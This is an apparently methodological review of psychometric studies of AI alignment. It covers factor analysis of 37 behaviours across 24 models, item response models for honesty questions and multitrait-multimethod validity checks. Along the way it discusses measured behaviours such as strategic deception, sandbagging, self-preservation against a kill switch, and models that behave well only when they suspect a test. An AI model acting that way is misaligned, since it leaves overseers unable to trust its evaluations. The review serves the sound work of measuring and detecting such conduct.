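Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5, where 5 is exemplary. Average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Petrova and Burden dropped 27 scenarios on which all models scored the same and ran a principal component analysis on the rest.

Petrova and Burden found that 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. The correlations had a mean of 0.540 and ranged from −0.260 to 0.936. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, above the parallel analysis threshold of 5.34, and was the only one to pass. Alpha was 0.978. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, much like the general factor in human intelligence.

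Loadings on the first component ranged from 0.963 for strategic deception to −0.113 for self-preservation. All scores are coded so that higher is better, and a high score on "deception", for example, means that the model refused to deceive. The eight behaviours in the honesty category had these loadings:

| Behaviour | What a high score means | Loading | Variance shared with the component |
|---|---|---|---|
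| Deception | Refuses to engage in deceptive practices | 0.955 | 91% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't agree merely to please | 0.885 | 78% |
| Honesty | Gives truthful information | 0.873 | 76% |
| Deception resistance | Stays truthful under pressure | 0.814 | 66% |
| Consistency | Keeps the same position across interactions | 0.710 | 50% |
| Lying by omission | Doesn't mislead by selecting information | 0.689 | 47% |
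| Evaluation awareness | Behaves appropriately when it knows it is being tested | 0.365 | 13% |
| Sandbagging | Doesn't underperform on purpose | 0.232 | 5% |

Most of these behaviours correlate across the 24 models. Models that resist sycophancy also tend to refuse to deceive. Petrova and Burden classify strategic deception, which has the joint highest loading, under non-manipulation, but most definitions of honesty would include it.

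The component isn't specific to honesty. Protecting users' privacy loads at 0.927 and avoiding long-term sabotage at 0.928, both above the behaviour called honesty. If the component is a real latent dimension, it is something like general good conduct. Honesty might still have a narrower factor of its own, which would show up as positive residual correlations among the honesty behaviours.

The published correlations allow only a small check of the one-factor model. Under one factor, deception and strategic deception should correlate at about 0.955 × 0.963 = 0.92, and they correlate at 0.932. Deception and boundary erosion (giving in to requests that gradually get worse) should correlate at 0.86 but correlate at 0.936. The largest gap is for goal stability and coercive persuasion, with a predicted correlation of 0.81 and an observed one of 0.928. These correlations are among the five highest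 of 666, so they would probably exceed the predictions even if the one-factor model were correct. None of the five is between two behaviours from the honesty category.

Petrova and Burden treat self-preservation as the notable exception and suggest that models with high general scores show less self-preserving behaviour. Their scoring implies the opposite, because a model gets a 5 for supporting a kill switch that could terminate it. A negative loading would therefore mean that generally better-behaved models supported the switch slightly less. But with 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 has a standard error of about 0.2, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

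### Whether the data support a single factor

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are too few for 37 behaviours. With fewer models than behaviours, at least 14 of the 37 eigenvalues are exactly zero and the standard checks of sampling adequacy can't be computed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats more than 100 models as a requirement for a valid factor analysis. Petrova and Burden argue that parallel analysis, the share of variance, alpha and the mostly positive correlations all support a single factor, but they also call replication with more models essential.

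The agreement among these indicators is weaker evidence for a single dimension than it looks, because the mean correlation almost fixes the other numbers. With 37 behaviours and a mean correlation of 0.540, alpha has to be 0.98. The first eigenvalue has to be at least 1 + 36 × 0.540 = 20.4, which is 55% of the variance and already far above the threshold. These results would follow whether the behaviours had one dimension or several correlated ones.

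Two correlated factors could produce almost the same figures as Petrova and Burden's. Suppose 36 behaviours form two equal groups, each reflecting one factor, and the factors correlate at 0.8. If behaviours correlate at 0.65 within groups, they would correlate at 0.52 between groups. The first component would then explain 59.5% of the variance and the second 7.5%, and alpha would be 0.98.

Parallel analysis would probably miss the second factor. Its eigenvalue is 2.7, which sampling noise from 24 models would raise to a little over 3, while random data of this size have a second eigenvalue of about 4. The comparison is biased against any factor that follows a strong first one, because eigenvalues must add up to the number of behaviours. In Petrova and Burden's data, the first component left only 14.7 of the 37 units of variance for all the others, whereas random data have no dominant component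 and spread the 37 units more evenly.

A fairer comparison would use random data with only the variance left after the first factor. A rough calculation from the published loadings suggests that the largest eigenvalue of such data would be about 2.7. The observed second eigenvalue is 7.8% of 37, or 2.9, which is too close to 2.7 to establish a second factor or rule one out. An overall score could be useful in either case. In the imaginary two-factor example, omega-hierarchical is 0.87, so most of the variance in the total score would still come from what the two groups have in common.

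The 24 models are also not independent. Anthropic and OpenAI models hold the top five places and Mistral models the bottom three. If models from the same company correlate at 0.8 on each behaviour, 24 models from these nine companies carry about as much information about a correlation as ten independent ones. A company that puts more work into safety training could raise all 37 scores for all its models, and Petrova and Burden say that the factor could be an artefact of developers applying similar training across objectives. They also suggest that training a model on one behaviour may improve the others, but testing this requires a separate experiment because it concerns changes within a model.

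*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models tested, those that completed fewer harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with the larger sample, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when one company's models were left out at a time.

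Petrova and Burden checked their AI judge, Claude, more carefully than they chose their sample. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human ratings on 50 conversations. They also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 conversations, and found that Claude favoured Claude models by only 0.01 points after adjusting for how generously each judge scored. However, Claude and the human raters often gave different reasons for similar scores, and they agreed very little on which faults a response had.

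A judge can create a general factor by favouring a particular style, as well as by favouring its own model family. For example, it might like cautious, well-organised writing and mark every answer from a cautious model a little higher. If this preference made up 20% of the variance in every score, two otherwise unrelated behaviours would correlate at 0.2. Other AI judges might share the preference, so agreement between them wouldn't rule it out. The worry is realistic, since Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that a shared AI-judge format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. Correlating deception scores from one judge with sycophancy scores from another company's judge would reduce the problem, but only 450 conversations, about 2% of the total, were scored by all three judges.

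Ceiling effects make the low loadings hard to interpret. All 24 models scored between 4.40 and 5.00 on evaluation awareness, and sandbagging scores also clustered near the top of the scale. When models differ this little, most of the variance in their scores may be noise. Noise reduces the observed loading to the true loading multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. If only 8% of the variance in sandbagging scores were real, a true loading of 0.8 would appear as 0.23. Sandbagging could therefore belong to the general factor or be separate from it, and finding out which would require harder scenarios.

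### How much of the factor is capability

Researchers have long worried that more capable models might simply handle difficult conversations better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extracted a general capability component from ordinary benchmarks and compared safety benchmarks with it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which appears to describe the same analysis, reports that about half of the safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated highly with capability.

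Capability scores often have a dominant factor of their own. Petrova and Burden cite Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models, in which a general factor explained 66% of the variance, though Burnell and colleagues had found three factors in 29 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found one factor that explained 75% of the variance in 156 models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that explained 95% of the variance across 23 cybersecurity tasks, but the analysis included only ten models.

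Petrova and Burden compared their general scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of ability that was available for 19 of the models. The correlation was 0.72, so capability accounted for 0.72² = 52% of the variance in the general scores. They describe this as substantial overlap that leaves nearly half the variance unexplained. With only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.40 to 0.88, which corresponds to 16% to 78% of the variance. Some of the models are related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

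Partial correlations show what this overlap would do to the behaviours. Take two behaviours that each load 0.8 on the factor, so that they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If capability affects them only through the factor, each correlates with capability at 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576. Holding capability fixed gives

(0.64 − 0.576²) / (1 − 0.576²) = 0.308 / 0.668 ≈ 0.46

The behaviours still correlate among equally capable models, but less strongly. If capability affects the behaviours only through the factor, adjusting every pair for capability lowers the loadings but leaves a single factor. In real data, capability probably also affects some behaviours directly. For instance, noticing bad unit economics takes arithmetic, while keeping a secret may not. The adjustment could then reveal separate groups of behaviours that had correlated with each other because of capability. Petrova and Burden report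 only the correlation with the general score, not a factor analysis of the adjusted scores.

The adjustment is also too weak if the capability measure is noisy. With a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation between capability and the factor would be 0.72/√0.8 = 0.80, and the partial correlation would fall to about 0.38. Measuring the wrong kind of capability causes a similar problem. Wang and colleagues adjusted for two tests of static knowledge and warn that these don't measure planning or tool use. After the adjustment, a model's reluctance to carry out harmful tasks still correlated at 0.72 with its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety training). They treat this as agreement between two measures of harmful compliance, not as evidence of general safety.

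It is unclear whether honesty scores should be adjusted for capability. If a model corrects a user because it knows the right answer, that is accuracy, which a test of honesty should hold fixed. But more capable models may also be more honest because companies give their best models the most honesty training. In that case, adjusting for capability removes some real differences in honesty along with the confound.

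### Other analyses from 2025 and 2026

Other studies found zero to three factors, partly because they used very different tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three in their safety benchmarks, with truthfulness separate from refusal strictness. Their sample was much larger than Petrova and Burden's, but TruthfulQA was their only benchmark meant to measure truthfulness, so the result is mainly evidence about whether honesty differs from refusing. The two studies may also disagree because they score refusals differently. Petrova and Burden's judge rates how well a model handled each situation, whereas a pure measure of strictness also gives higher scores for refusing harmless requests.

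Desai and colleagues found the same kind of split. They tested 53 models on capability and safety benchmarks, and asked whether one latent score per model could predict its answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate scores could. For refusing harmful requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals, separate scores improved the AUROC by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of concepts. For pairs of benchmarks with the same label, the average gain was 0.032 for safety and 0.012 for capability. These results show that a shared label doesn't reliably indicate that scores on two benchmarks vary together, though the safety concepts tested, such as bias, privacy and refusal, don't include honesty.

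Wang and colleagues ran a parallel analysis on five scores from 18 models and retained no components. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. They conclude that their sample is too small to support any latent structure. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used only six models, but its benchmarks were more relevant to honesty. Two of the four were TruthfulQA and a test of sycophancy, and the other two covered social bias and excessive refusal. Gringras estimated how reliably a composite of the four would rank models and got 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. With so few models, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be useless or very good.

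A dominant factor may also measure something other than its name suggests. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects from personality to values and well-being. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second explained 12.0%. A first component this large does not by itself show that empathy, mindfulness and a need for certainty are nearly the same trait in language models.

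To look for other explanations, Plisiecki and colleagues had three people rate 300 of the questions without seeing the models' answers, and 289 of these could be matched to the component. Models high on the component tended to agree with statements about inner experience and disagree with socially desirable ones. On many of these questions, models also disagreed less with each other when the prompt told them to answer as a typical human. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims human-like experiences and how far it gives socially desirable answers, but the ratings explained only 22% of the differences in how strongly questions were linked to the component. It would be useful to test Petrova and Burden's general factor in the same way, for example by having people rate which scenarios reward caution or a particular tone.

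### Two ways of misreporting confidence

Honesty about one's own uncertainty seems to have at least two parts. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions. After answering, each model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on being right. Cacioli turned these choices into six indices modelled on the scales that clinical psychologists use to detect distorted answers in personality tests. Two of the indices measure overconfidence by how often a model keeps wrong answers and how often it bets on them. Two others measure excessive withdrawal by how often a model withdraws correct answers and how often it withdraws answers to questions on which at least 85% of models keep theirs.

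The two overconfidence indices correlated at 0.82 and the two withdrawal indices at 0.99, but keeping wrong answers (overconfidence) correlated at only −0.10 with withdrawing from the consensus questions. Two components explained 50.2% and 44.4% of the variance. The first is about as large as in the six-test example, but the second is nearly as large, so a single score for "honesty about uncertainty" would not show whether a model errs toward overconfidence or withdrawal. Each overconfidence index was internally consistent across six types of task, with alpha above 0.9.

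Part of this structure comes from how the indices are defined. One of the remaining indices is the rate of withdrawing correct answers minus the rate of withdrawing wrong ones, so it is an exact function of two indices already in the analysis. The two withdrawal indices also count many of the same decisions. The near-zero correlation may be partly due to DeepSeek-R1, which tended to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones, and scored almost four standard deviations above the other models on excessive withdrawal. A model that simply withdraws a lot would score high on one kind of index and low on the other, so without this outlier the correlation might well be clearly negative. Cacioli calls the 20 models a derivation sample and says the reference values need replication on other models.

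### Correlations between responses

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, compared scores across individual responses instead of across models. Eight versions of Google's Gemini answered 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, under three sets of instructions, producing 8,830 responses. An AI judge rated each response for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance with the request. Sycophancy correlated at 0.40 with untruthfulness and at 0.36 with compliance, and untruthfulness correlated at 0.32 with compliance. Keough describes this pattern as "a unified failure mode".

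These correlations are modest, but with only three scores, the first component would still explain 57% of the variance, close to Petrova and Burden's 60%. One factor with loadings of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.54 reproduces all three correlations exactly. This fit is not evidence for a single factor, because testing a one-factor model requires at least four scores.

The correlations also mix several sources of variation. A direct instruction not to agree with false premises cut average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 on the five-point scale. If it also lowered the other two scores, pooling the conditions would make all three correlate even if they were unrelated under any single instruction. The judge gave all three ratings in one call, so its overall impression of a response could have influenced each of them. 94% of the untruthfulness ratings were at the best possible value, so the correlations with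 that score depend on the roughly 530 responses that were rated worse. Keough therefore treats the link between sycophancy and untruthfulness as co-occurrence in one judge's ratings, without independent confirmation that the responses became less accurate.

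## Item response models for single honesty questions

Petrova and Burden ran their factor analysis on scores that each averaged about 24 scenarios. An average can't show whether its scenarios measure the same thing. A sycophancy score, for example, might mix giving in to experts with giving in to upset users. Analysing single questions avoids this problem, but most questions yield only a pass or a fail, and ordinary factor analysis works poorly on such data.

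The one-factor model relates each question's pass rate to the factor with a straight line, so it can predict pass rates below 0% or above 100%. Correlations between pass/fail questions also depend on how hard the questions are. If half of all models pass one question and 90% pass another, the correlation can't exceed 1/3, even when every model that passes the harder question also passes the easier one. Questions with equal pass rates don't have this limit. Questions of similar difficulty therefore tend to correlate more strongly, and factor analysis may report two factors where there is only one dimension.

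### The two-parameter model

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve. In its two-parameter logistic model, a language model with truthfulness θ passes a question with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ has mean 0 and variance 1. The difficulty b is the level of truthfulness at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance of passing rises near b.

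Suppose a user with a mathematics PhD insists on a wrong integral, and a model passes if it keeps its correct answer. With discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1, an average model passes 18% of the time, a model one standard deviation above average 50%, and a model two standard deviations above average 82%. If a were 0.5, the rates would be 38%, 50% and 62%, and a pass would be much weaker evidence of a high θ. A discrimination of 1.5 corresponds to a factor loading of about 0.66.

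A simpler version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives every question the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it for all eight of their safety benchmarks because discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

With two dimensions, the model becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

where θ₁ might be resistance to mistaken users, θ₂ openness about the model's own misdeeds, and d how easy the question is. If truthfulness is one dimension, adding θ₂ should not improve predictions.

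### Checking a pair of questions

Suppose a second question has a = 1.5 and b = 0. Models at θ = 0 pass it 50% of the time and the first question 18% of the time, so under local independence they should pass both about 0.50 × 0.18 = 9% of the time. If they pass both 16% of the time, the questions share something besides θ. This could be a second dimension, such as resistance to experts, or wording, if both questions mention a PhD. Rewriting one question with a different kind of user would help distinguish these explanations, since the excess over 9% should disappear if it was due to wording.

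Multiplying the pass rates of two questions gives the share of models that pass both only among models with the same truthfulness, θ. If truthfulness is normally distributed, 50% of all models pass the easier question, 25% pass the harder one and 18% pass both, which is more than the 13% given by 0.50 × 0.25. A single dimension predicts this excess because more truthful models do better on both questions.

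The check also needs many models. Among 24 models near θ = 0, about two (9%) should pass both questions, while a rate of 16% would mean about four. With 100 such models, the gap between 9% and 16% is about 2.4 standard errors.

### Q3 and clusters of questions

Yen's Q3 statistic extends this check to language models at every level of θ. The researcher fits the one-dimensional model and estimates each language model's θ. Each response's residual is its score (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus P, the predicted probability of a pass. Q3 is the correlation between two questions' residuals across language models. In the example, an average model that passes both questions has residuals of 0.50 and 0.82. A joint pass rate of 16% gives a correlation of 0.36.

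Under local independence, Q3 averages about −1/(J − 1) for a test of J questions. It is slightly negative because the same responses also determine the estimates of θ. Analysts often flag pairs above 0.2, but large benchmarks produce many such pairs by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed 134 models' responses to 5,055 questions at the item level. With 134 models, Q3 has a standard error of about 0.09, so roughly 130,000 of the 12.8 million pairs would exceed 0.2 even with only one dimension. Analysts can set a safer cut-off by simulating responses from the fitted one-dimensional model, with the same numbers of models and questions, and seeing how high Q3 gets.

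Clusters of questions are more informative than single pairs. If ten sycophancy questions have an average Q3 of 0.15 with each other and −0.05 with questions about concealment, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a shared format could still be the cause. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe a benchmark template that pairs a short correct answer with a detailed flawed one, so a preference for long answers could affect many questions at once. To separate format from content, a test should use several formats for each kind of honesty question and repeat each format across several kinds.

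### Comparing one dimension with several

Adding dimensions always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so models with different numbers of dimensions should be compared on held-out data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models with one to four dimensions to the responses of four-fifths of their 134 language models, then calculated how probable the remaining fifth's responses were. They repeated this until every language model had been held out once. Dividing their log-likelihoods by the 677,370 responses and exponentiating gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the observed responses.

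| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | Average probability of the actual response | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

BIC, which penalises extra parameters, is best with two dimensions, while held-out prediction keeps improving by shrinking amounts as dimensions are added. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that at least two dimensions are robust. Yet, as in their factor analysis, these dimensions mainly separate refusing from other behaviour. Even the factor called truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests. Their main analysis assumes that TruthfulQA has one dimension, and they don't report testing this separately.

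They also held out individual language models, so close relatives of a held-out model could remain in the data used for fitting. A dimension that describes only one company's models would then also improve the predictions. Holding out whole model families would prevent this.

### When a question works differently for one family

A question shows differential item functioning when equally truthful models from different groups have different chances of passing it. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a maths test taken by native English speakers and people still learning English. The same could happen with language models if one company trained on a public honesty question that its competitors never used.

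If the question about the integral has b = 0 for one company's models and b = 1 for another's, average models from the two companies would pass it 50% and 18% of the time. That gap would be about 2.3 standard errors with 20 models near θ = 0 from each company, and 1.6 with ten from each. Few companies have released that many models. Of the 192 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with, 36 came from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral, 17 from OpenAI and 16 from Google. Testing all 817 TruthfulQA questions at the 5% level would also flag about 41 by chance.

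Putting two groups on one scale requires some questions that work the same way for both. If a company had trained on most of the test, its models' estimated θ would rise, and the few questions it had not trained on would look biased against them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits separate item response models to 53 tables of responses, divided by language and sometimes also by subject. This design could be adapted for model families.

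A single model can be anomalous in the same way. Land and Bikel looked at questions whose official answers seemed wrong. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with the apparent errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider this consistent with the model having seen the benchmark's answers in training, though they couldn't check.

A model may also behave differently during an honesty test if it suspects it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious during an evaluation, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. When the caution applied only to some questions, this method caught at least 80% of cases under all three prompts. When it applied to every question, the method caught only 18–20% under two of the prompts, because a uniformly cautious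 model looks like an ordinary model with a different θ. For the same reason, the method could miss a model that is honest only during tests.

### Few respondents, guessing and near-copies

Studies of language models usually have far more questions than respondents, which makes the estimates less reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. In the other half, these questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

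Even differences in discrimination are hard to detect with very few respondents. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to six sets of pass/fail judgements. Five of the sets covered only six or 15 AI systems, and in all five the one-parameter model scored best on both AIC and BIC. Such small samples would probably not reveal a second dimension either. Chen and colleagues assume one dominant dimension and leave Q3 and multidimensional fits to future work.

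Land and Bikel used item response models to find questions with wrong official answers, and the method became less accurate with fewer respondents. With 114 language models as respondents, 98% of the 100 most suspect questions did have wrong answers, according to labels from GPT-5.4. The figure was 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. A test of dimensionality may well need more models than this search for bad questions did.

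Guessing adds a floor to the curve. The three-parameter model is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where c is the chance of passing by luck. With four options, c is about 0.25, and an average model passes the hard question about the integral 39% of the time instead of 18%. Lucky guesses weaken the correlations among hard questions most, so ignoring them can create a false second dimension for difficulty. Yes/no questions are worse. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) measures sycophancy with 52 moral dilemmas. The model first answers yes or no, and then answers again after the user suggests the opposite. A model that answered at random would appear to resist the user half the time.

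Refusals create another kind of floor when a test counts only lies as failures, as MASK's Honesty Score does, because a model can pass by evading every question. The parameter c has one value per question, so it can't correct for evasiveness, which varies between models. Evasiveness would appear as a second dimension even if honesty had only one.

Scoring noise can hide a real dimension. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected TruthfulQA answers from the same models again, the median model received a different verdict on 25% of questions, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, which uses a different kind of judge. Noise as large as TruthfulQA's lowers both discriminations and residual correlations (Q3), so a low Q3 on that benchmark would be weak evidence for one dimension.

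Near-copies of a model can make local independence appear to fail when it holds. If 100 unrelated models at θ = 0 satisfy local independence on the two example questions, adding 20 copies of one model that passes both brings the pass rates to 58% and 32%. If the answers were independent at those rates, 19% of the models would pass both, but 24% do. Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's. They note that their 114 remaining models still amount to fewer than 114 independent respondents.

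### What studies of language models assume

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, argue that a single ability may be enough to describe language models' performance. The models all learn by predicting internet text, and they suggest that this shared objective dominates performance even after further training. They say they validate the assumption on five subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but they report how well various statistics find faulty questions, which doesn't test the number of dimensions. The argument is also weaker for honesty than for knowledge, because companies try to instil honesty mainly through later training, which differs between companies.

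Evidence from a larger MMLU dataset favours a strong general ability, with some exceptions. Xie, Xu and colleagues analysed 4,272 models and 13,232 questions in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026). They estimated a separate ability for each of 56 subjects and a general ability as close as possible to all of them. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly to pull the subject abilities together. The median correlation between subject ability and general ability was about 0.99, but the correlation for college mathematics was only 0.66.

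When Xie and colleagues forced all subjects to share one ability, the proportion of questions with zero discrimination, which provide no information about ability, rose from 19.6% to 30.0%. The ranking also changed, with 271 models falling by more than 1,000 places.

Near-copies could explain part of this, because an unusual pattern shared by one series of models can look like a general feature of language models. About 98% of the 4,272 models are community variants, mostly built from a few base models. Seventeen of the top 20 belong to one series, whose scores Hugging Face users had questioned. When the item response model used a single ability, those 17 dropped to between 33rd and 854th place.

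Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, compared a multidimensional model with a Rasch-style one on 11 sets of questions, holding out a fifth of the questions at a time. The Rasch-style model ranks language models in the same order on every question in a set, while the multidimensional model can change the order from question to question. The multidimensional model consistently predicted better which language models would get a question right. This counts against a single ability, but Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of AUROC across questions, so the comparison reflects the questions that each method predicted best and may not hold for typical ones. When they applied a model to a different set of questions, it often did little better than chance at predicting which questions a given language model would get wrong.

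In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question in advance on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, rather than estimating dimensions from responses. They apply the ratings to 15 models and 63 tasks. They chose this approach partly because fitted factors and question parameters depend strongly on which models and benchmarks a study includes. Honesty questions could be rated the same way, for instance on how much knowledge they need and how much pressure they apply.

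### The smallest useful study of honesty questions

A limited search found no item response model fitted to MASK or sycophancy questions, and none that tests whether different kinds of honesty question share one dimension. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes sets of questions for future tests of dispositions, including whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure.

A minimal study could use 40 pass/fail questions, ten for each of four behaviours: agreeing with mistaken users, lying under pressure, inventing sources and hiding errors. Refusals would need a separate code, so that evasive models don't count as honest. The questions about mistaken users should be ones that a model answers correctly when nobody disagrees with it.

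The number of models a study needs depends on how small a departure from one dimension it should detect. If every question has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0, a ten-question score has a reliability of about 0.80. With one dimension, the scores for different behaviours would correlate at 0.80. With four dimensions that correlate at 0.7, the scores would correlate at 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56. By a rough calculation, about 40 unrelated models would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart. If the dimensions correlated at 0.9, the study would need about 200.

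Even the lower number is hard to reach. The 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied came from 36 developers. If models from the same developer correlate at 0.8 on each test, they provide about as much information as 20 independent models. If they correlate at 0.5, the equivalent is about 43. Researchers testing today's models might therefore find clearly separate kinds of honesty, but they could hardly distinguish a single dimension from several closely related ones.

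The main analysis would compare a one-dimensional model with a four-dimensional one on models from held-out developers. If four dimensions predict better and the residual correlations group by the four behaviours, a single dimension is not enough. If they group by question format instead, the extra dimensions probably come from wording. Varying the system prompt of a single model would avoid the shortage of independent developers, but it would test only the within-model version of the claim.

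## Checking that honesty measures agree with each other and differ from accuracy

A study that finds one dimension behind its honesty questions still has to show that the dimension is honesty. It could be factual knowledge, caution, or skill at a particular question format. Psychologists check for this by testing convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different things agree weakly enough to be told apart.

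### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed checking both at once. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend partly on the trait it is meant to measure and partly on the method it uses. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods each and puts all the correlations in one table.

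One of their examples uses data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, measured through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12, while classmates' ratings of honesty and school drive correlated at 0.78, about as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings (0.80). The high correlation is more likely to come from a halo effect, in which children who like a classmate rate that classmate highly on everything, than from a general factor of good character. Someone who had only the ratings might have inferred the general factor.

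The same could happen with language models. Suppose a researcher measures honesty under pressure and factual accuracy, each with both multiple-choice questions and free-text answers that an AI judge scores. The correlations across models in this example are invented.

| | Honesty, multiple choice | Accuracy, multiple choice | Honesty, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, multiple choice** | 0.60 | | |
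| **Honesty, free text** | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| **Accuracy, free text** | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table.

| Requirement | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures of the same trait correlate substantially | 0.55 | Met |
| They correlate more than different traits measured by different methods | 0.55 against 0.30 | Met |
| They correlate more than different traits measured by the same method | 0.55 against 0.60 | Not met |
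| The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method | Needs at least three traits | Can't be checked |

The two honesty tests converge, but tests that share a format correlate more strongly (0.60) than tests that share a trait (0.55). A simple model treats each score as the sum of four independent parts: one common to all four tests, one specific to the trait, one specific to the format, and a remainder. The common part accounts for 30% of the variance, because only that part can produce the 0.30 correlation between honesty in one format and accuracy in the other. The trait accounts for another 0.55 − 0.30 = 25%, the format for 0.60 − 0.30 = 30%, and the remainder for 15%. In this example, a multiple-choice honesty score reflects its format slightly more than it reflects honesty specifically.

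Averaging the two formats helps a little, raising the share specific to honesty from 25% to 32% and lowering the share specific to format from 30% to 19%. The share common to all four tests stays large, and the table isn't enough to identify its source. More capable models may be both more accurate and more honest, or the two formats may overlap, for instance because both reward confident answers.

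These comparisons would be hard to reproduce in a real study. With 50 unrelated models, the gap between 0.55 and 0.30 is about 2.2 standard errors, but the gap between 0.55 and 0.60 is only 0.4. Distinguishing 0.55 from 0.60 would take more than a thousand unrelated models. A realistic study could therefore show that honesty measures converge and that format effects are large, without establishing which is larger.

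Method effects of this size occur in AI benchmarks. Desai and colleagues used shared format and shared concept to predict how similarly two benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension or refusal rank models. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only as AI-judged or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-text refusal tests.

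They also offer a test for mislabelled benchmarks that would suit honesty benchmarks. It checks whether a benchmark correlates more strongly, on average, with others that share its label or with those that have a rival label. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, the average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ asks questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the text only says that both go to the gym, so a model can fail through prejudice or poor reasoning. An honesty benchmark that correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with other honesty tests would have the same problem.

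### Correcting for unreliable tests

Two honesty tests may also correlate weakly because both are noisy. If r is the observed correlation and the reliabilities are the shares of variance that aren't noise, the correlation between noise-free scores would be

r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the observed correlation is 0.40 and both reliabilities are 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.625. In the study of schoolchildren, the word-association test of honesty had a reliability of only 0.38. The correction raises its correlation with classmates' ratings from 0.12 to 0.22, so noise was not the main reason for the disagreement.

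The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If one AI judge scores both tests and its bias toward cautious prose accounts for 0.15 of the observed 0.40 correlation, the formula should use only the remaining 0.25, which gives a corrected value of 0.39. Dividing the full 0.40 by 0.64 also inflates the part that comes from the judge's bias.

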